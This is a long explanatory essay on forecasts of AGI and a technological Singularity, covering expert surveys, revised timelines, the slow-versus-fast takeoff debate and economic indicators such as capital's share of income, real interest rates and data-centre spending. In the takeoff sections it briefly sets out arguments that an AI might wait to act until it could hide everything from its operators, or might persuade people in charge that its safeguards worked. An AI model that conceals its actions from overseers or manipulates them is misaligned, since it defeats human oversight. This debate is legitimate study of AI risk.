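The panel's definition of AGI is unusually exact. Someone must be selling an AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 2065. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date for even odds is closer to 2057.

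The gap between 2047 and 2116 is the most puzzling, because both dates come from the same survey. It seems to come mostly from the wording of the questions. Both questions were about when automation would become feasible, and occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too, and the dates ought to be close. The review attributes the gap to deployment, on the view that full automation of labour requires businesses to adopt the technology, but neither question was about adoption. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers and recommends reporting a spread, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

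Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Policy may prevent that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If governments or companies did slow it down, a later arrival would not prove the forecast wrong.

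None of the events in the table is a Singularity in the economic sense. In a survey published in March 2026, the median academic economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year.

The panel also forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Vinge compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind, so these figures are perhaps the nearest thing to a panel forecast of one.

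### How far the dates have moved

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that every group has brought its dates forward in recent years and that none looks especially reliable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers moved their median date for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for automating every occupation from 2164 to 2116. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that AGI would exist by 2050. The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, though the definitions of AGI differ.

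The researchers' dates look steadier over a longer period. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2047 median falls inside that earlier range, so these researchers were not postponing AI by a year for every year that passed.

Individual forecasters have moved their dates much further. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median dates for AGI from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project, which published it. Some early entries are reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different events.

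| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates given in January 2026 were later partly because of a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April the dates were getting earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

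The November update followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They admit that the model was wrong and haven't settled on why. Their new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate, so the range of plausible dates is probably wider than "2027" suggests.

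### Discredited or corrected?

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction for 2027, but they had mostly compared two different statistics. When *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in each of the next two years, and less in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030 or later.

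Even a real delay wouldn't discredit a forecaster. Forecasts should change when evidence arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. If a forecaster expects to give an earlier date next year, the reasons for that expectation should already have moved the date. A forecaster who postpones the date by a year every year fails this test. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they pass it better than most, although a move from 2070 to 2027 in four years suggests that the first date rested on little evidence. Surveys whose dates keep moving earlier may fail in the other direction, with respondents reacting too slowly to evidence.

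A detailed forecast can also be useful when its dates are wrong. *AI 2027* included enough numbers for Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, to estimate that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to 70–90%. At 65%, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Some of the scenario's other predictions were simply wrong, including that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

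A forecast of this kind is reasonable if it names an event that people could recognise, spreads its probability over many years and changes with the evidence. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast names such an event but gives only a single date. His 2045 forecast also gives a single date, and its event would be hard to recognise. The heads of AI companies gave a five-year period but did not agree on what would arrive in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does well on the first two criteria, and its near-term answers can be checked. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of success on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR's measurement had already reached 3.1 hours, close to the year-end prediction, before the survey closed.

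Forecasters should also disclose their interests. Company leaders need investors to believe that powerful AI is near. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, which is more urgent if the danger is close. Social pressure can also influence forecasts. Lifland used to discount early dates from people in AI safety, because he thought the field attracted people who already believed them. He later moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, and thinks he did so at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. Superforecasters probably have less at stake, but Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress more than the AI experts had.

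## Would society be visibly disrupted before a Singularity, or would it come without warning?

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI differ by decades, so visible signs that a Singularity was close would be useful. Social disruption can be such a sign only if it normally comes first. Some theorists expect years of upheaval, while others expect life to go on much as usual until the last days before a Singularity.

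### Vinge's symptoms

In 1993 Vinge described "symptoms" that he expected to increase as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the long-predicted "true technological unemployment" arrived. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. People in other creative fields would face the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

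Vinge also looked for signs that no Singularity was coming. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised against trusting any single trend and preferred to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. If progress was going to level off, software would become more bloated with less to show for it, and enormous projects would fail. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explained how such failures could stop hardware progress too. If nobody could write software that made good use of faster chips, customers would stop wanting them, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, would then fail even though chips had not reached a physical limit.

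So far the opposite has happened. Demand for AI chips is so strong that their total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Another of Vinge's signs is that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in power brings the same gain. This sign is harder to use because, as with chess ratings, whether software fits the pattern depends on how people measure its effectiveness.

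Vinge expected symptoms of an approaching Singularity, but he thought the event itself would probably surprise everyone, perhaps even the researchers who caused it while "just tweaking some parameters". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which would last years, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* (2008) describes how one might begin, with a research group trying variations on its theory until one experiment works and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge thought this possible partly because malicious software can spread very quickly and because early humans changed their surroundings far faster than other animals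 did.

Social disruption could show that a Singularity is approaching without showing when it would happen. Vinge (2010) thought that the run-up to the Singularity should be easier to foresee than the world after it. But he never specified how much unemployment to expect, or how many years before the event, so the symptoms he described can't be used to predict its date.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge gave two reasons to take the idea seriously: life has tended towards greater complexity over a very long time, and computer hardware has improved exponentially. He borrowed Hanson's image of machine abilities as a rising sea to describe the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do. By the end of the 1900s, the sea had turned a continent of these tasks into an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any island was safe. He also allowed that people might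 never agree on whether a Singularity had happened. If humanity, its networks and its databases together became a superhuman intelligence, there might be no explicit evidence of it.

### The case for visible change first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so a slow takeoff would be unmistakable in economic statistics before the most extreme growth began.

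Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone should build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The very powerful AI would already transform the economy, which gives investors a strong reason to fund it. He gives an example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate that quotes much of the 2018 essay. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would only radically change the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world where, in Christiano's words, "crazy stuff is already happening".

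Even a "slow" takeoff could take only a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. That is somewhat faster than the five years his simulation gave with best-guess inputs. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Schools, courts and legislatures often take longer than that to change a policy.

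### The case for ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, and that historians could always point to some precursor. But he doubts that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect.

His main reason is that some processes have thresholds. He again compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction dies out if each reaction triggers 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing if it triggers 1.001. His favourite example, from evolution, is that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress towards getting there.

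Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their usefulness, whereas engineers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky still thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can produce very general ability. Both points are reasonable, but AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are worth a great deal of money even though they lack some abilities that most people have.

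The reactor comparison also supports Yudkowsky less than it first seems to. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 more, one improvement leads to ten in total. At 0.99 it leads to a hundred, and at 0.999 to a thousand. If AI approached the threshold of 1 gradually, it would therefore produce growing effects that researchers could notice. They would get no warning only if one discovery carried AI most of the way at once, or if AI covered the remaining distance too quickly for anyone to measure.

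Yudkowsky's other reason is that laws and habits hold back the economy more than a lack of technology does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly bring the vaccine to patients any sooner. Governments that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Christiano expects the delay between invention and widespread use to shrink gradually as AI gets better, so systems of intermediate ability would spread at an intermediate speed. Yudkowsky answers that only an AI powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy would escape these delays, and that such an AI would already be extremely dangerous.

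The argument from regulation is strong for medicine and construction, but much weaker for software that anyone can buy online. It also implies that we can't infer much from low growth about how capable AI is. The short forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes this point. If governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools without everyone getting rich. A commenter asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not.

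Yudkowsky adds that warning signs may be missing when people most need them. If an AI could hide only 95% of what it was doing, its operators would catch the rest, so it would have reason to wait to act until it was certain it could hide everything. He also doubts that disruption would make people respond as Christiano imagines. During the Covid pandemic, he says, regulators kept to their slow pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

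### How late growth shows up

Even without a threshold, AI output could grow very fast for years before anyone noticed it in economic statistics. In a reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano works through a simple case in which AI perfectly replaces human labour, total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year, and counts years from when AI and human output are equal.

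| Year | AI's share of total output | Growth of total output over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.06% | 3.0% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| −5 | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| −4 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| −3 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| −2 | 11% | 11% |
| −1 | 26% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 53% |
| +1 | 74% | just over 100% |

World economic growth often varies by a percentage point from one year to the next, so economists would struggle to detect AI's effect on it until about three years before the crossover. Two years later, growth would already be past Nordhaus's 20% threshold. AI grows at a constant rate throughout this example, and the change looks abrupt only because AI starts as a tiny share of the economy and has to triple many times before it noticeably affects total growth.

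This case barely counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, because the first four-year doubling ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, a one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling had finished, and takeoff would count as fast. A modest difference in growth rates can therefore change the classification.

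Christiano thinks AI output has been growing faster than threefold a year, but gives several reasons takeoff might be slower than the example implies. People and AI can produce more together than separately, which brings some of the gains forward. New computers take time to build, and AI research needs computers as well as researchers. Much of AI's recent growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

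Other considerations point towards a faster takeoff. Very few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems could. Research might therefore speed up once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Christiano originally gave fast takeoff a 30% chance but raised this to 40–50% in the reply, so he is now quite unsure whether his own test would be met. Almost all of that probability is for cases near the border between slow and fast takeoff, and he gives less than 10% to a truly abrupt jump.

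### Has output ever skipped a step?

Christiano extends his definition to periods of other lengths, so that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, for example. This allows a rough check against history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output for exceptions, where output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period at most four times as long.

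The search found only two cases in which output doubled in less than a quarter of the time any earlier doubling had taken. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and every earlier doubling had apparently taken more than 24,000 years. AI Impacts is less sure of this second case. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

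Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before 1300. This isn't an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined until 1300.

Both exceptions are near the beginning of farming, which fits Hanson's account of a jump between growth modes. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because growth sped up much more gradually then.

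This is weak support for a slow takeoff. There have been only two transitions of this size, and one of them probably skipped an intermediate step. The estimates of ancient output are also thousands of years apart and mostly guesswork, so small corrections could add or remove an exception. AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet for the search was temporarily wrong. The farming case does at least show that economic growth can change a lot without first passing through an intermediate rate. But that change took thousands of years, so it would hardly have felt sudden to the people living through it.

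### Too late before the economy speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the contact author for that search, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. His *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays. He sees no particular reason for them to happen together, and thinks the point of no return could easily come years earlier.

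One reason is cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could still be worth it to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. At first, an AI with bad aims might only have to convince the people in charge that its safeguards worked and that their critics were paranoid.

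Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it would already have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly following its old trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

The comparison shows that power can shift enormously without faster economic growth. But anyone who watched armies, ships and treaties instead of output would have seen colonial conquest happening. It took about two centuries, and in the Americas it destroyed whole societies long before 1700. Kokotajlo says the analogy is far from perfect, and in a reply in the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the writer concedes that the Industrial Revolution supports part of the argument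 less than they had thought.

Critics have objected that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably do at least one of the things that lead to a point of no return. His answer seems more plausible for persuasion or hacking, which need few machines, than for anything that needs factories or armies. Others reply that every measure is imperfect, but output can at least be counted. Kokotajlo would still prefer a less exact measure that tracks the right thing. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP, because investors can react to profits they expect years later.

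He also proposes a different test for slow takeoff, which asks whether smaller AI failures come before catastrophic ones, whether several AI systems and projects compete, whether many people are worried, and whether the world has become strange in other ways. By this test, takeoff could be slow and highly disruptive while GDP grew normally. He describes a case in which AI alarms everyone and brings companies huge profits, but new products take years to spread. GDP growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.

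### Which view fits 2023 to 2026?

By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while the world economy was still growing at roughly 3% a year. Yudkowsky would expect this, but Christiano's example also implies it. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year, or about a thousandth of world output. In the table, AI has that share between six and seven years before the crossover, and at that point it adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to growth. Revenue is only a rough measure of what AI adds, since customers may gain more than they pay and some AI output merely replaces human output. Even so, growth figures up to 2026 are hardly evidence for either view.

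Investors' behaviour fits Christiano's view better. Davidson's model included a "wakeup time", when investors realise how important AI is and start spending far more on it. His January 2023 report put this at around 2034, which *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* already called much too conservative. Companies did not wait for human-level AI before spending heavily, and weaker systems have earned them a lot of money.

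AI's part in its own development has also grown in stages. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but suggested that the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour. It has lasted longer than that. AI has been helping to write research code for well over a year, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems are still the wrong kind. In 2021 he called GPT-3's generality shallow, and expected a more deeply general design to cause the real jump. But the more work today's systems take over, the less such a jump would surprise people.

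Christiano may therefore be right that AI will improve gradually but wrong that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose the first one-year doubling began at the start of 2029. Takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period, and the last period that could qualify is 2025 through 2028. If output grew by about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 or 2028, and annual doublings soon afterwards, is in practice forecasting a fast takeoff, however gradually AI has improved. If the doublings begin in the late 2030s, there is still plenty of time for a slow takeoff.

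The sooner a Singularity comes, the less warning GDP can provide. If forecasts of an early Singularity are right, people would have to look for warnings in AI's capabilities, in how much AI research AI does itself, and in disruptions too small to affect overall economic growth, such as the loss of particular kinds of work.

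## What measurements would show a Singularity approaching, and what do they show now?

Economic growth may speed up only in the last few years before a Singularity, but other economic changes might begin earlier. Nordhaus used a model of an economic singularity to predict how income, investment and productivity would shift as computers replace labour. He turned these predictions into six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

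### Nordhaus's six tests

In the model, growth can rise without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, so Nordhaus tested that condition first. Estimates for the whole economy are so close to 1 that the data can't reliably show whether the true value is above or below it. Information capital alone seems to replace other inputs more easily, though the elasticity for information equipment may have been below 1 since 2000. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous, and it is nearly uninformative because the model makes opposite predictions above and below 1.

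Productivity growth should rise as the fastest-improving input takes over more of production. Nordhaus tested this using total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The test was negative, because the growth rate rose from the late 19th century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Even a positive result would have been weak evidence of an approaching Singularity, since any good run of inventions can raise productivity growth.

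As a Singularity approaches, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, because firms would spend ever more on computing compared with wages. By Nordhaus's measure, the share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 since 2000, so this test was positive. But he counted all income except employees' pay as capital income, including rent on housing and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists think housing and measurement errors explain much of the rise.

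The ratio of capital to output should also rise faster and faster as a Singularity approaches. It had been falling slowly since 1960, a second negative result, because information capital was too small a part of the total to reverse the decline. Information capital's share of all capital should approach 100%, and this share was rising. Most of the increase came from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

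The sixth test checked the statistics themselves. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that Silicon Valley was causing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would show unexplained gains. He found no broad gains of this kind up to 2014, so this test was negative too. The test can't detect unrecorded improvements in things people buy for themselves, such as mobile phones, and Nordhaus accepts that some exist.

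### A straight line to 2100

Nordhaus used the two positive tests to estimate how far away a Singularity was. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was roughly 40% in 2015. If it kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend fitted to recent data, it would reach 80% around 2100. Fitting the trend to different years moves that date by up to twenty years. The same method gave a date more than a century away when applied to information capital.

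A straight line seems an odd way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. In Nordhaus's model, though, the capital share itself barely accelerates. If α is the share and σ the elasticity, then

yearly rise in α = α(1 − α) × (σ − 1)/σ × (growth of effective capital − growth of labour)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, capital's share of income is 40%, and effective capital outgrows labour by 13% a year, the share rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year. When the share is 80% and output is growing by 20% a year, the share rises by about 0.8 points a year. It therefore climbs quite steadily while economic growth goes from ordinary to explosive.

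The projection is weak because its slope depends on the elasticity and on how fast computers improve, and AI could change both. If the elasticity were 2 instead of 1.25, the same growth in computing would raise capital's share from 40% by 1.6 points a year. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share at the start of 2030 is 15 points lower than it would have been without AI. That is about four points a year from mid-2026, roughly nine times Nordhaus's slope. His data end before the first large language models, so they reflect how quickly older software and machines replaced labour. The year 2100 is a fair estimate of when the old trend would reach 80%, but it doesn't help much in judging whether that trend will last.

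### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats part of this exercise with current data. It follows twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The lab dropped the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also left out unrecorded productivity, which standard accounts omit by definition, but hopes to add its own measure later.

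The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because either a rise or a fall could be a sign of a Singularity, which weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. Chips and data centres may accumulate before they produce much, which would raise the ratio. But once machines did most of the work, better technology would get more output from each unit of capital, and the ratio would fall.

To decide what counts as unusual, the lab fits a straight trend to each indicator, typically using data from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator deviates from it. It then simulates many histories in which the trend stops in 2010 and only random deviations continue. The lab counts the indicator's average over the past year as mild evidence of a transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of these histories, strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th, and evidence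 against one if it is at or below the 20th.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
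| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. The only change from an earlier version of its tracker was that the rating for the real interest rate had moved from neutral to mild.

Both strong readings continue trends that are much older than today's AI. Because the simulated histories stay flat after 2010, any indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually look strong. If capital's share had simply followed Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, it would now be about 7.5 points above its 2010 level, even if language models had no effect. The lab deliberately set the thresholds this way because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That is defensible, since the model does predict a long rise, but "strong" is a misleading word for a trend that was already under way in 2005.

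Some of the readings could also be due to chance. An indicator that had only drifted randomly since 2010 would have a 20% chance of counting as mild or strong, so we would expect about two or three of the twelve to do so by luck, and six did. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks because several indicators overlap. For example, software directly affects two of them.

The supply-chain measures are less likely to rise by accident. The price of a phone pays workers and owners at the phone company, at the chip factory that supplies it, and at the factory's own suppliers. The lab traces the money through all these suppliers and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital. A share of 100% would mean machines were making more machines without paid labour, which is the loop that explosive growth needs. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

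### Interest rates as a forecast

All but one of these indicators measure what has already happened, whereas interest rates also depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, borrowers have to offer lenders more, and real interest rates (those left after subtracting inflation) go up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this as a test of AI forecasts in an online post, which they developed into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their starting point is a standard rule:

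r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth, and σ now measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, not an elasticity between inputs. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 1% plus expected growth. Expected growth of 2% then gives a rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ.

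In the data Chow and colleagues examined, real interest rates had never exceeded 5%, and at the end of 2022 the ten-year and thirty-year US rates were both 1.6%. The researchers concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years, and probably not within thirty. If investors were wrong, anyone who realized it could make money by betting that rates would rise.

Rates have risen since then. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Under the simple rule, this corresponds to expected growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary.

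But the simple rule assumes that people are certain about growth. When they are uncertain, they save mostly for futures in which they are still relatively poor, so a small chance of enormous wealth hardly changes the rate. The table uses the same ρ and σ but assumes that growth over the next ten years will average either 2% or 30%.

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
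| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 31% |

The rise from 1.6% to 2.91% would mean that investors now give explosive growth about a 13% chance if AI alone had caused it, but other causes are at least as plausible. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that the increase in ten-year yields since February is mostly in real rates, not in compensation for inflation. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that three models link much of this year's rise to higher expected short-term rates. Both effects would follow if investors expected faster growth, but also if they expected a stricter central bank.

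Long-term yields, however, have fallen around major AI model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 such releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most when forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their date for AGI.

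Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found the same pattern in the natural real rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but its changes in the three-day windows around AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news from central-bank meetings for none. Most of the rise is therefore unexplained, and AI could still have contributed through gradual changes in opinion between releases.

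Nobody knows why bond yields fall on good AI news. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi consider, the fall implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss explanations in which people expect faster growth. AI might enrich shareholders while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out, or it might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

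The first of these explanations is a serious problem for the interest-rate test. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early would still push rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) supports the original prediction for a different reason. In its model, people race to own capital before AI arrives, which could raise rates well in advance.

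Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that economic growth is "not really one thing". For example, someone who expects AI to produce a costly treatment for ageing in 2036 has good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

These objections weaken the test, but it is still useful. Real interest rates of 10% would be hard to explain unless investors expected some kind of upheaval, so their absence is evidence against a widespread, confident belief in explosive growth soon. A rate near 3% is compatible with many beliefs, including the belief that a Singularity has a moderate chance of happening.

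### What the spending on data centres implies

Companies' investment is another sign of what people expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

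They estimate that the five companies owned about $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, a quarter of which wears out each year. Total investment from 2024 to 2027, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, is $2,452 billion. After replacements, this is enough to make the stock 2.7 times as large. In their model, a company's ideal stock of capital rises in proportion to its productivity, so the companies are investing as if AI had made that part of the economy 2.7 times as productive.

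None of the five companies has published a forecast for 2027, and leaving that year out of the same formula lowers the multiple to about 2.0.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | AI's addition to GDP by 2030 | Average addition to yearly growth, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
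| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

They chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the 25% chance of their "singularity" comes from that assumption, not from the investment data. Average growth in that scenario also stays well below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, so "singularity" overstates it.

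The multiple of 2.7 measures what managers seem to believe, and Wachter and Wachter discuss how they could be wrong. The spending might be a bubble, like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company might also be building enough to win the whole market, though they can't all win it. Calculated separately for each company, the multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a large expected gain doesn't depend on adding rivals' plans together. Wachter and Wachter write that if the gains never come, this will have been the largest misallocation of capital in history.

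The model also suggests that interest rates are a weak signal. Its long-run expected growth is about 7% a year, which would imply a real interest rate of 8% under the simple rule. But growth is so uncertain that people keep saving as a precaution, and with moderate risk aversion the safe rate rises by only about half a point.

### Output, productivity and pay in late 2026

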